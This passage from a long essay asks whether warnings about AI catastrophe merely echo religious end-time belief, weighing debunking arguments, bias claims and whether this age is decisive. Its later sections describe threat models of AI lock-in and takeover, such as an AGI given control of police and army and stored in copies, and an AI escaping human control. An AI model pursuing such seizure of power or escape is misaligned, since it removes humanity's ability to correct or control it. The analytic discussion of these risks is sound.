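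The most obvious difference is that people who warn about AI usually think the catastrophe is preventable. Moravec and Kurzweil, by contrast, called the future they predicted inevitable, and Hugo de Garis, another writer Geraci discusses, suggested that it might be inherent in the laws of physics. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) misses this difference when it applies a six-stage religious scheme to AI: a soiled world, a prophecy, a tribulation, a threat to human survival, an intervention and a utopia. It concludes that in both the Christian and AI stories the cataclysm is "not only inevitable but necessary" for paradise. That may describe what some enthusiasts believe, but Yudkowsky wants governments to prevent the cataclysm.

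But some religious prophecies also describe an end that people can prevent. In the Book of Jonah, the prophet announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days, the people repent, and God spares the city. Tertullian, a Christian writing around AD 200, said that Christians prayed for the end to be delayed. In New York from 1970, Veronica Lueken reported messages in which the Virgin Mary warned of a world war and a fiery comet, and her followers believed that prayer could avert them. The folklorist Daniel Wojcik calls such beliefs "avertive apocalypticism". These beliefs resemble warnings about AI more closely than Miller's prophecy does.

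The remedies differ more clearly. Lueken's followers relied on prayer to change God's mind. People who fear AI propose safety tests, limits on computing power and international treaties, and an atheist or a sceptic can examine whether these would work. The distinction isn't always sharp. Members of the Church Universal and Triumphant, a new religious movement in Montana, prayed to prevent a nuclear war they feared in 1990, but they also built underground shelters. The shelters were ordinary engineering, though they were meant to protect the members rather than prevent the war.

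### Revelation, Babel and the Antichrist

Some recent talk about AI is literally religious. In September and October 2025, Peter Thiel, a technology investor, gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco. He suggested that the Antichrist would gain power by promising to protect people from catastrophes, including one caused by AI. He named Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg, whom others accuse of sounding like prophets, as examples of the type.

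In autumn 2026 Joseph Hutchinson, a Baptist pastor in South Carolina, told his congregation of about 150 that "AI wants to be God", according to a column in Mint. He thought AI surveillance would play a part in the end times described in Revelation. He also hoped AI would find cures for diseases, and agreed with President Trump that America shouldn't slow down and let China get ahead. The end times didn't scare him, because he was ready for the Rapture, but he worried about people who weren't.

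Other churches have raised religious concerns about AI without predicting the end. They are asking how to protect human dignity. Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical in May 2026 on "safeguarding the human person" and compared the temptations of AI with the Tower of Babel, a story about human pride. The National Association of Evangelicals issued a policy statement, and the Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) held a summit.

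Thiel and Hutchinson both take a premise from the Bible, and their conclusions have no support without it. The arguments of Bengio and of Cunningham and colleagues contain no such premise, so a reader who thinks Revelation is about the Roman Empire can assess them like any other argument.

Still, the two kinds of talk influence each other. Hutchinson said that people who hear predictions of doom conclude that "the preacher must have been right". Here secular warnings strengthen a religious belief, whereas Geraci looked for religious influence on secular talk. There is a large audience for this, since 39% of respondents to a December 2022 Pew survey believed they were living in the end times. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said he is "very uncomfortable" with people ascribing religious force to AI models.

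### How far quotations can take the argument

Geraci showed that the work of two influential writers shared the structure of ancient apocalypses. Showing the same for a whole field is much harder. He defined Apocalyptic AI as popular science that promises immortality through mind uploading and the resurrection of the dead, so his main examples were bound to fit. Even among them he found exceptions, such as the engineer Kevin Warwick, who expected people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies.

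Geraci did look for evidence beyond the books, but what he found was mixed. In a survey promoted by robots.net and other outlets, 30% of the robotics enthusiasts who responded had read at least one of them. But respondents chose whether to take part, and people can read a book without believing it. At Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told Geraci that they had never discussed these ideas. In 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special report on the Singularity, in which most contributors thought it was far off or impossible. Geraci took the report as proof that the idea was gaining importance. That is a reasonable claim if he meant public attention, but if criticism counts as evidence of influence as much as praise does, almost any publication would support his conclusion.

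His main texts also date from 1988 to 2005, before most of the evidence people now argue about. Chan and colleagues write far more cautiously than Kurzweil did. It would take a different study to find out how many current papers resemble each.

Another problem with Thelot's essay is that it takes the six stages from different people. The complaint about the human body comes from transhumanists, the fear of job losses from a much wider public, and the deceptive machine from Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Many people hold one or two of these beliefs, and Yudkowsky holds several, but combining them doesn't show that any one person believes all six stages.

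The pattern researchers find also depends partly on their interests. In *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk”*, Ali criticises Geraci for neglecting race and reads the same kind of material as an expression of white anxiety.

The scholars in The Conversation collected every article containing "apocalypse" or "apocalyptic" from three American newspapers between 1980 and 2023, rather than choosing quotations by hand. After they removed articles centred on religion or entertainment, 9,380 remained, on nuclear war, disease, climate change or AI. Nuclear war was the main subject until the end of the Cold War, and climate change later took its place. AI hardly appeared before 2016, but in 2023 it overtook nuclear war for the first time. This is good evidence that journalists use these words for many different dangers. It can't show what AI researchers believe, or whether anyone who used the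 words had a redeemed world in mind.

A better study would take a random sample of papers, essays and interviews about AI and ask several readers to mark each feature without knowing who wrote the text. It would also need a comparison group, such as warnings about pandemics and antibiotic resistance. If the readers found the features about as often in those warnings, the pattern would be common to warnings in general, and calling it religious would add very little.

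## Does a religious resemblance or a psychological origin discredit the argument?

Suppose a careful study found that writing about AI follows the pattern of end-time belief more closely than writing about pandemics does. Many readers would trust the writing about AI less, but they would be right only if the resemblance is evidence about how the writers reached their conclusions. The same question comes up when critics trace the belief to other origins, such as a wish to feel important or a company's need for investors.

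### The inference at its best

*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum by a student of philosophy and religious studies, argues that predictions of an AI apocalypse parallel religious narratives and that this should make them less credible. The student was 95% sure of this, but unsure how much less credible the predictions should be. The essay is mainly a reply to Toby Ord, who gave AI about a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century and climate change about 0.1%. The student trusted climate scientists more than AI researchers on this subject and wanted effective altruists to put climate change first.

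The student had three reasons to distrust the AI researchers: they lack a reliable method, their field has a record of failed promises, and their predictions share a history with Christian end-time belief. That record includes a 1973 British report in which James Lighthill found that most AI researchers were disappointed with the previous 25 years, and Japan's Fifth Generation project, which cost about $850 million and had achieved little when it ended in 1992.

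The shared history is the only ground for doubt that depends on the resemblance to religion. A poor method or a poor record would count just as much against a forecast about fusion power, and both can change. When a reader pointed out that recent forecasts of AI progress had often been too cautious, the student agreed that this made the risk somewhat more credible.

That objection is strongest as an argument about how beliefs spread. People who grew up with stories in which history ends in paradise or ruin may find any story of that shape convincing. Such a story would win believers whether or not it was true, so its popularity and a reader's own feeling that it sounds right would both be poor evidence for it. This applies to atheists too, because they grow up with the same stories. One reader of the essay also suggested that many effective altruists come from strict religious backgrounds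 and may be drawn to a plain choice between salvation and destruction because it relieves uncertainty.

### Interests in place of faith

El Louadi traces the belief to economic interests. Following the technology critics Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff, he argues that the claim of existential risk "functions primarily as an ideological distraction" from the growing power of a few companies and from surveillance capitalism, Zuboff's name for making money by collecting data about people's behaviour. He thinks the claim also helps those companies avoid antitrust and privacy rules by letting them present themselves as the only competent guardians of AI, and persuades the public to accept present harms in order to prevent a future disaster.

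Even if the claim serves the companies in these ways, it could still be true, just as a corrupt government can use a real foreign threat to distract voters. The companies' interests also explain some believers much better than others. They may explain why a company's chief executive talks about superintelligence, but they don't easily explain why Hinton left Google to warn about it.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether this distraction happens, using survey experiments with more than 10,000 participants, published in 2025. Headlines about catastrophic AI made participants worry more about catastrophe, but no less about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence about the public but weaker evidence about legislators, who have limited time and might still spend it on the wrong problem.

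El Louadi cites data as well as interests. Annual spending on AI research rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. He takes this as a sign of diminishing returns. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, and the best models were already near 90%, so the gains had to shrink. He also acknowledged in November 2025 that his data did not rule out a later acceleration, and METR has since reported signs of one at Anthropic.

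His argument about evidence is separate from his argument about interests. If AI can't improve itself, the catastrophe he doubts is unlikely, even if everyone who warns of it has nothing to gain. If AI can improve itself, the companies' motives don't make the catastrophe any less likely.

### Causes and reasons

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim because of where it came from, without looking at the reasons for it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Joshua Mhlakela's date for the Rapture reportedly came from a dream too. Chemists accept Kekulé's ring because it explained what they found in the laboratory, and they would accept it wherever he had got the idea.

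Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the example of Karl Marx, who may have had a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Some people have suggested that this was the source of his ideas about alienation. Kahane thinks it would be absurd to reject the ideas because of this, since a critic has to find a fault in the reasons Marx gave.

But the origin of a belief sometimes does matter. If somebody decides what to believe by tossing a coin, the belief is unjustified, because the coin would have landed the same way whatever the truth was. Philosophers call an argument of this kind a debunking argument. Kahane sets out its structure in two premises and a conclusion:

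1. A certain process explains why a person holds a belief.
2. That process does not track the truth.
3. So the person is not justified in holding the belief.

In *Debunking arguments*, Korman finds the same kind of argument in disputes about colour, mathematics, morality, religion and time. Each argument moves from a premise about what does or doesn't explain a belief to a negative conclusion about that belief.

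The first premise is harder to establish than it looks, because every belief has causes, and many of them don't discredit it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins with his belief that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy, which he holds because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both causes the belief and is a good reason for it.

Some causes of a belief neither support nor undermine it. Kahane points out that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician. This doesn't cast doubt on relativity, because his musical talent only affected whether he looked at the question. To debunk a belief by pointing to its cause, a critic has to show that an unreliable process explains it so completely that nothing sensitive to the truth played a part.

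Even showing that someone would have held a belief whether or not it was true doesn't discredit it. The American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a grandmother who sees that her grandson is well. If he had been ill, the family would have told her he was well to spare her the worry, and she would have believed them. She still knows that he is well, because she can see him. A belief loses its support when an unreliable process would have produced it regardless and the person has no independent evidence like hers.

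Kahane also stresses that a successful debunking argument shows only that someone's confidence is unjustified, not that their belief is false, since even a belief chosen by coin toss can be true. If a critic proved that everyone who fears AI does so because of the Book of Revelation, that fear would stop counting as evidence. The probability of a catastrophe would then depend on the other evidence, and the critic would have given no reason to think that AI is safe.

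### Two believers

Suppose someone thinks AI will soon transform the world and settle its future. She has seen films about machines taking over, her friends talk about AI constantly, and she likes the thought of living at the turning point of history. She has never looked at any measurements of AI progress. If AI had stopped improving in 2023, the films and her friends would have been the same, and she would probably still hold this belief. Her belief is therefore unjustified in Kahane's sense, though it may be true.

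The second saw the same films and became curious. He read METR's reports and the criticism of them, and learned that Cunningham and colleagues doubt that AI's self-improvement is self-sustaining yet. He had thought it was, so he lowered his estimate. The films explain why he started reading, as Einstein's lack of musical talent may explain why he took up physics, but they don't explain why the estimate went down.

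The second believer could still be fooling himself. Kahane distinguishes finding good reasons for a belief after acquiring it from merely rationalising it, where the bias that produced the belief also determines the choice of reasons. The two can look alike from the outside, and the best way to tell them apart is to see how the believer responds to unwelcome evidence. Somebody who says beforehand what would change his mind, and then changes it when that evidence appears, is probably not rationalising.

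A critic can't discredit the argument, or a person who checked it, by pointing to someone who believes it because she likes the story. Popular causes attract such people even when the causes are true. Most people are somewhere between these two believers, because they haven't read the research but trust somebody who has. How well justified they are depends on whether the people they trust checked the argument, and on whether they had any reason to think so.

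The religious objection therefore needs evidence that the old story explains what the researchers concluded, and Geraci's comparison doesn't supply it. The story quite possibly interested many researchers in AI but had little effect on what they found.

### When the origin stops mattering

One fact screens off another when anyone who knows the first learns nothing more from the second. A falling barometer is a sign of a storm, but somebody who already knows the air pressure learns nothing more about the storm by looking at the barometer. Evidence can screen off the origin of a claim in the same way:

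P(claim | all the evidence, its origin) = P(claim | all the evidence)

The equation holds only if the person has all the relevant evidence and can judge it correctly. If a drug company reports that its own drug works, the source matters a great deal to a reader who sees only the headline. It matters less to a reader who has the full data, and hardly at all to one who has repeated the trial.

People can check only part of the argument about AI. Suppose an argument has ten steps and is sound only if every step is right. A careful author gets each step right 98% of the time, and an author carried away by a good story does so 80% of the time. Readers check as many steps as they can and find no mistakes. The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the readers' checks are perfect and that mistakes in different steps are independent.

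| Steps that nobody can check | Chance the argument is sound: careful author | Chance the argument is sound: author carried away |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 11% |
| 2 | 96% | 64% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

Who the author is matters a great deal when nobody can check any of the argument, but it stops mattering once readers have checked every step. If two steps remain unchecked, a careful author is still much more believable than a careless one, but only because readers have to take those two steps on trust.

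The AI case is closest to the middle row, because people can check the steps about capability but not yet the ones about control and permanence. If someone likes the story, that is a poor reason to doubt METR's measurements but a reasonable one to doubt that person's confidence about permanence. MacAskill's suspicion of the hinge claim also applies most strongly to permanence, since it concerns people whose reasoning nobody can verify.

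Readers who check every step of an argument can still miss what the author left out. An author who wants a conclusion to be true may stop looking once there is enough evidence for it, and all of that evidence may be sound. Hostile critics are useful because they look for the evidence the author didn't look for.

### Löwith and Blumenberg

Philosophers had a similar dispute about the idea of progress. In *Meaning in History* (1949), the German philosopher Karl Löwith argued that modern philosophies of history are secularised eschatology. He thought the ancient Greeks saw events as rising and falling in cycles, whereas Jews and Christians expected history to move towards a goal. He argued that modern thinkers kept this goal but left out God. Marx was one of his main examples, and he compared Marx's working class to the chosen people and the classless society to the kingdom of heaven.

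Hans Blumenberg, also a German philosopher, replied in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966) that in Christian eschatology something breaks into history from outside, while progress comes from what people do within it. He also traced the idea of progress to two groups who did not promise to bring history to completion. Astronomers had discovered that they needed observations made over many generations, and writers had argued about whether they could surpass the ancients.

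Blumenberg accepted that later thinkers made such promises but explained them differently. He argued that Christianity had taught people to ask what history as a whole was for, and that they kept asking after they stopped accepting the Christian answer. They then stretched the modest idea of progress to answer a question that was too big for it. He called this reoccupation, because a new idea takes over the position the old answer had held.

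He also disliked the accusation implied by the word "secularisation", which once referred to the seizure of church property and so suggests that modern ideas are stolen. He thought anyone who makes the accusation should be able to identify what was taken and show that it belonged to Christianity first. A likeness between two stories, such as the one Geraci found, doesn't show that.

If Löwith's account is right for AI, the expectation that history has one decisive turning point comes from the Bible, and people read it into the data on AI progress. They should then ask whether anything except habit supports it. The measurements would still stand, because METR's time horizons come from testing AI models and don't depend on that expectation. On Blumenberg's account, researchers have made real discoveries about AI, and people are using them to answer an old question about how history ends. The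 discoveries deserve to be judged on their merits, but people will be tempted to claim more than the discoveries support.

Löwith's account is more plausible for Moravec and Kurzweil, who promise an end to death, while Blumenberg's fits recent research better. Cunningham and colleagues began with a narrow question about research productivity, and mostly other people use their answer to predict humanity's fate. On either account, the step that deserves distrust is the inference from what AI can do to a final outcome for everybody.

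### Climate change as a religion

If resemblance to religion discredits a claim, it should also discredit the claim that people are warming the planet. In a 2003 speech, the novelist Michael Crichton called environmentalism a religion, with an Eden of unspoiled nature, a fall into pollution, a coming day of judgement and salvation through sustainability. Scholars have made the comparison more carefully. A commenter on *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, who had worked on climate for almost ten years, cited research by Mary Douglas, Aaron Wildavsky and others on how parts of modern environmentalism resemble religious sects.

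Climate campaigning does resemble religion, but the planet is still warming. The student cites a review of 17 climate models from 1970 onwards. All 17 correctly projected warming, and 10 also got the rate about right. This evidence is equally strong however religious the campaigners sound.

The theory of the greenhouse effect is also older than the apocalyptic language about it. Another commenter pointed out that it dates from 1824, long before anyone had measured a rise in temperature, and asked whether the scientist who proposed it was more a prophet than a scientist. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated how much the earth would warm if the air held more carbon dioxide. A religious fear of the end can't explain his conclusion, because he later wrote that the warming would give people a better climate.

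The student replied that AI predictions resemble religion much more than climate predictions do, because climate change is gradual, whereas the AI apocalypse is a sudden event that brings a virtual heaven or a world remade by a single being. This fairly describes Moravec and some of Yudkowsky's scenarios, but not the forecasts in which people gradually hand over control to many AI systems.

The commenter who worked on climate also thought the student was comparing different things. Many of climate science's intermediate predictions have come true, but so have many predictions about the speed of AI progress. The catastrophe has not happened in either case. The student answered that longer fire seasons and melting glaciers already look apocalyptic. These are serious harms, but not the end of civilisation. Another reader doubted that most climate scientists predict human extinction.

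People also have to separate two claims about the climate. Measurements settle whether the planet is warming, and a resemblance to religion doesn't change the result. Whether warming will destroy civilisation is much less certain, and it is reasonable to ask how much the old religious story about the end of the world makes the answer feel obvious.

The single example of climate change refutes the rule that any claim resembling religion is false, but it doesn't show that the AI claim is true, and the AI claim has nothing like the basic physics of carbon dioxide to support it. To learn how much a religious resemblance should change our confidence in a claim, someone would have to compare how often it occurs among real dangers and among imaginary ones.

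### Biases on both sides

Psychology can easily explain belief in an AI catastrophe. People are attracted to drama and to the thought that their own generation or profession will decide everything. Psychology can explain disbelief just as easily. People have made plans for careers, pensions and children that assume a recognisable future, and they want things to stay normal. They also don't want to look gullible, and people who dismiss prophets have usually been right.

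Alexander's *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019) argues that a determined critic can find a bias for either side of any question. If the question is whether to build a colony on the moon, supporters may have watched too much science fiction or work for companies that want the contracts, while opponents may dislike technology or lose interest in anything that takes more than a few years to bring benefits. People notice mainly the biases that work against their own side. In one study, supporters of Israel and supporters of the Palestinians watched the same video, which the experimenters had tried to make neutral, and each group thought it favoured the other.

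*When and Why People Deem Explanations “Debunking”* reports an experiment with a similar result. People were more sceptical of scientific explanations that traced a belief to abnormal workings of the mind when they held the belief themselves, and less sceptical when they opposed it. Anyone who finds it obvious that AI researchers are acting out a religious script, or that sceptics are in denial, should allow for this tendency.

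Alexander still thinks it fair to point out a bias in some cases, for example when it is news to the listener, when somebody has measured it, or when a less biased source is available. The usual accusations about AI do poorly on all three:

- Everyone already knows that AI companies want investors.
- Armstrong and Sotala did measure one supposed bias, the habit of predicting human-level AI just within one's own lifetime, and found no sign of it.
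- Superforecasters have less at stake than AI researchers, but they did even worse at predicting AI's success in the mathematical Olympiad.

Alexander asks whether to trust the people most affected by a question more or less than everyone else, and he found no clear rule. A tobacco executive is a bad judge of whether cigarettes are dangerous. But if a medieval king and a Jew are debating whether to expel the Jews from England, it would be perverse to discount what the Jew says because he has more to lose. Like the executive, AI researchers have a financial interest, but they also know things that outsiders don't.

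Alexander thinks people do best to look for their own biases, because they know them better than other people's and can do something about them. The student who wrote the Forum essay did this, admitting to being "extremely distrustful of anything that looks like a religious narrative". That distrust is also a bias, probably a common one among the atheists who argue about AI online, and some of them may dismiss a sound argument because it reminds them of religion. Alexander counters his own dislike of communism by seeking out good arguments for it, and this would work as well for someone who finds the AI story too exciting or too embarrassing.

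### Where to look harder

The resemblance to religion is a reason to check more closely the steps where a familiar story could take the place of evidence. Stories about the end of the world usually have one decisive moment, one all-powerful being and only two possible outcomes, after which nothing important changes. An argument about AI may include any of these elements because the evidence supports it, or because the story would feel incomplete without it.

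Ord, for example, says that if researchers created an AI that surpassed people in almost every domain, humanity should expect to lose control of its destiny. The student objected that humanity has never been a single body in control of its destiny, and that a few people have always had far more power than the rest. The student also thought that imagining one machine taking control in an instant makes it harder to see what is already happening. By 2018 machines made about 80% of the daily trading decisions on the US stock market, and companies were beginning to use automated systems to hire and fire people. The student feared that many such systems, all built to maximise profit, could do great harm even if none of them was superintelligent.

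This version of the danger involves no single machine or moment, and the student, who distrusted anything that looked like religion, still found it frightening. Anyone can test other arguments about AI the same way, by removing the parts that also appear in Revelation, restoring only those that have evidence of their own, and seeing how much of the conclusion still follows.

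## Would rapid AI progress make this the decisive age?

Showing that AI will transform the world within a few decades is not enough to show that this age is decisive, because the transformation might leave the long-run future about as open as before. Electricity changed how people live and work in almost every country without settling humanity's future. Democracies and dictatorships both built power stations, and later generations could still change their laws, rulers and beliefs.

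The AI claim differs from failed prophecies mostly in having evidence of change. METR's time horizons, the AI research loop and the experts' better forecast on the mathematical Olympiad all concern how soon very capable AI will arrive. But the prophets characteristically claimed that their own age would settle everything. Miller needed no separate argument for this, because he believed the God who was about to set up the kingdom would also make it last for ever. People who make the claim about AI have no such guarantee, so they need another reason to think the outcome would last.

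### From great change to a decisive age

The claim that AI makes this the decisive age has four parts:

1. Transformative AI, which changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, arrives soon.
2. Its results persist for as long as civilisation does.
3. People alive now can steer those results.
4. No later time matters more.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that somebody gives these parts probabilities of 80%, 40%, 50% and 50%. The probability of the whole claim is then

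0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.08

So a person who is fairly sure that transformative AI is coming soon might still give the whole claim only 8%. Certainty about the timing would raise this only to 10%, whereas doubling the figure for persistence would raise it to 16%. Someone who wants to know only whether the age is decisive, and not whether anyone can do anything about it, could reasonably leave out steering, which would also give 16%.

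The parts are not independent, so multiplying is correct only if each figure assumes that the earlier parts are true. If AI makes some institutions permanent, later generations will have less to decide, so the figure for "no later time matters more" should be higher. Raising it to 90% brings the total to about 14%. But if AI develops very fast, people have less time to understand what they are doing, and their chance of steering it falls. Lowering that figure to 20% brings the total back down to about 6%. Dividing any claim into enough parts can also make it look improbable, so nobody should treat the 8% as an estimate.

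### Could AI make an institution permanent?

The best-known argument for persistence is in *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022). They argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would let people preserve detailed instructions for almost any set of values and build institutions that would competently pursue those values "for at least millions, and plausibly trillions, of years".

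On their definition, a feature of society becomes locked in when there is suddenly much less uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run. The world can still change after that. For example, a government could keep changing its laws after something had already settled who would benefit from them.

MacAskill explains how this might work in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He imagines that one power dominates the world and wants to keep a constitution in force forever. It could take four steps:

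1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give that AGI control of the police and the army.
3. Store copies of it in many places, so that no single disaster destroys them all.
4. Reload an original copy from time to time, to check that the AIs now in charge still have the same goal.

The last step answers the objection that an AI's values might drift, as human values do. Human values seem to be a loose mixture of habits and intuitions that experience gradually changes. A stored copy of an AI has had no new experiences, so its values haven't drifted. MacAskill compares consulting such a copy to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever somebody needs to interpret the US Constitution. But in 1791, three years after ratification, Madison and Hamilton disagreed about whether the Constitution allowed a national bank. An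 old copy of an AGI might likewise be unsure about a case that nobody foresaw.

The plan also requires people to give an AGI exactly the goal they choose, which nobody can yet do reliably. If they got the goal slightly wrong, every copy would have the same mistake. An AI that escaped human control might impose its own goals, but it too would have to make sure its successors kept them.

MacAskill argues more generally that AI could remove the main causes of change. In the past, rulers died, children grew up with different values from their parents, inventions upset the existing order, and rivals invaded. With advanced technology, rulers might live indefinitely or copy their minds, and people might choose the values of the next generation. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Eventually there might be little left to invent. Some critics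 object that human affairs have always been in flux. He answers that past flux doesn't show that change will continue, since a roulette ball also moves unpredictably before it settles, as it always does, in one slot.

Marx argued similarly that class conflict caused political revolutions, so revolutions would end when there were no more classes. Communist governments took over private industry, but their officials became a new privileged group, and many of those governments later fell. MacAskill's list of causes of change is longer and includes the death of rulers. But he could also have missed a cause that nobody has noticed because it has never acted alone.

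Competition is one cause of change that might remain. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of the paper, suggested that several immortal rulers or AI institutions with conflicting values might keep evolving by natural selection. MacAskill's full paper offers some answers. Countries might sign treaties that AIs enforce, if each could verify what the other's AIs would do. Or defence might become so much easier than attack that nobody could take anything from anyone else, so the first groups to settle other star systems might keep them indefinitely. These outcomes are possible, but every past defensive advantage, from castles to trenches, has proved temporary.

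A regime could become permanent in stages. If it could make itself secure for 10 years, it could use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". But the chance of failure would have to keep shrinking with each extension. If each had a 90% chance of success, the regime would have only about a 35% chance of completing ten, which would take it through roughly 20,000 years.

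Many people would try to make their preferred order permanent. MacAskill points to Pope Innocent III, whose crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, began in 1209. The sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. But the Catholic Church lost much of northern Europe to Protestants in the sixteenth century, so destroying one rival did not make its position permanent. Finnveden and his colleagues explain how an order could become permanent better than earlier rulers or revolutionaries did. But they mainly argue that lock-in is possible, and they give much less reason to expect that anyone will achieve it.

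### Would surviving this century settle anything?

Human extinction would be permanent, so it would settle humanity's future. It might not end civilisation, though. MacAskill thinks that if most other mammals survived, another species would probably build a civilisation eventually. It is less clear whether surviving this century would settle much, a question Thorstad examines in *High risk, low reward*.

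He starts with a simple model from Ord. Every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

v × (1 − r) ÷ r

If the risk is 20% a century, the whole future is worth only four centuries like this one. If it is 0.1%, the future is worth nearly a thousand. In this model, reducing this century's risk by a tenth, without changing the risk in later centuries, is worth a tenth of a century like this one whatever the original risk was. This is because a tenth of a higher risk is a larger reduction, but the future it protects is worth less.

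Survival now is worth far more than that only if the risk falls sharply afterwards. The table shows the value, in centuries like the present one, of cutting this century's risk by one-tenth if the risk starts at 20% a century and then drops.

| Risk per century after the danger | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
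| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces this danger only for a weekend, so it makes sense for them to spend a great deal on surviving it. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die even if they survive the weekend.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall far enough. People think this century is dangerous because of new technology, and later centuries will have even more powerful technology. Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser, but Thorstad finds few details in their work about how this would happen or how much safer it would make people.

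Thorstad takes an economic argument more seriously. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later wrote *Situational Awareness*, argued in 2020 that as people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying. They should therefore spend more on safety, so the risk of extinction should rise for a while and then fall towards zero. Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of the danger, while most people who fear extinction blame technology. He adds that safety technology can be dangerous too, since a machine that could push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. The result also depends on societies spending the ideal amount on safety, but each country would prefer to let the others pay.

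Thorstad deliberately leaves out the possibility that matters most for the AI claim, which is that AI itself ends the dangerous period by putting civilisation under a single authority that can manage every other risk. The danger could then be over within decades. But the authority would have to keep working for an extremely long time, so the argument from survival would depend on much the same kind of persistence as the argument from lock-in.

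His calculation shows that a high estimate of the risk this century is not enough to make the century decisive for those who survive it, though it doesn't show that the risk will stay high.

### Who could steer it?

Fast progress would make the future harder to steer. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, consider what would happen if AI packed a century of technological progress into a decade or less. In an 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill asked listeners to imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 at that speed. Three months would separate the start of the Manhattan Project from the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would last a little over a day. Robert Kennedy, who helped manage the real crisis, thought the government would probably have taken much riskier actions if it had had 24 hours instead of 13 days.

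The decisions would also come in quick succession. MacAskill and Moorhouse list new weapons of mass destruction, dictatorships that rely on AI, races to claim resources in space and the treatment of digital beings. They argue that people can't always leave these problems for later AI systems to solve.

It is also much easier to affect the future than to do so predictably. MacAskill suggests that it could matter for a very long time whether the United States or China becomes dominant after superintelligence arrives. People could certainly influence that race, but to steer the long-run future they would need to know how the winner would behave long after everyone now in government had gone. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill acknowledges that his case "stands or falls" with the concrete actions people can take, and that his own list contains only potential actions.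 This is probably the least developed part of the argument.

### Why a later age might matter more

In 2020 MacAskill argued against the present being decisive without relying on the very low prior. People's ability to improve the long-run future has grown over time, mostly because their knowledge and opportunities have grown. Both will probably keep growing, so later people should have more influence than people today.

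MacAskill gives the example of a well-educated European in 1600, who believed that witches could summon storms and that mice grew out of piles of straw, thought slavery was natural, and had no idea how long the future might be. If this person had wanted to improve the distant future, leaving money to people in 2020 would probably have done more good than spending it. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of someone in 1970, because scientists did not describe nuclear winter until the 1980s. People in 2320 may be as amazed by today's beliefs as we are by those of 1600. MacAskill reasoned that, all else equal, someone with a 60% chance of using resources well should hand them to someone with an 80% chance.

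This is an extrapolation too, and it holds only while later people remain free to use what they know. A lock-in this century would take that freedom away. People who expect lock-in can therefore answer MacAskill's argument, but those who doubt it have a good reason to think that later centuries will matter more. The argument also gives people who fear lock-in a reason to prevent it, whatever values it would preserve, since their descendants would probably choose better ones.

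MacAskill also pointed out that an unusual time need not be the most influential. People now live on a single planet, where one group can reach everyone else almost instantly. This will no longer be possible once civilisation spans many stars, but spreading that far might take thousands of years. Even if people settled the asteroid belt, light would cross it in about an hour, so influencing everyone would still be easy. This makes the next few thousand years special, but not this century in particular. Rapid change may even reduce people's influence, because it ruins long-term plans.

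An earlier age could also have mattered as much as ours. In his 2025 paper, MacAskill imagines the United States winning the race to superintelligence and AIs then enforcing institutions based on its liberal ideas. In that case, the country's founders would have shaped the very long-run future from the 1780s, and people today would be completing what they began.

### How far MacAskill has moved

MacAskill's change of mind in 2025 was partly about method. In 2020 he had relied mainly on the outside view, which means judging a case by the record of similar ones. He told 80,000 Hours that he had since been informally comparing this with the inside view, which means reasoning from how the thing in question works. He thought people who used the inside view had done better at forecasting the spread of Covid, the arrival of vaccines, solar power and progress in AI, though he wished he had kept a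 more formal record. These forecasts all concern change over a few years, so even a perfect record on them would be little evidence about whether anything will last for a million years.

His later paper gives a figure for permanence. He expects this century to reduce the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, by about a third. For example, if the future will be either wonderful or worthless, that reduction would result from a one-in-three chance that this century settles which it will be and otherwise leaves the question as open as before. He thinks most of the reduction will come from things other than extinction or an AI takeover, such as who holds power and what values they entrench. In his summary of the paper, he is "not very confident" that the events he describes will happen, and gives a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence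 explosion will begin within ten years.

A third is an enormous share for one century of a future that could last billions of years, and it is very hard to reconcile with the tiny prior he defended in 2020. But it also means he expects about two-thirds of the uncertainty to remain in 2100, so he has not claimed that this age will largely settle the future.

### Slow effects that people can correct

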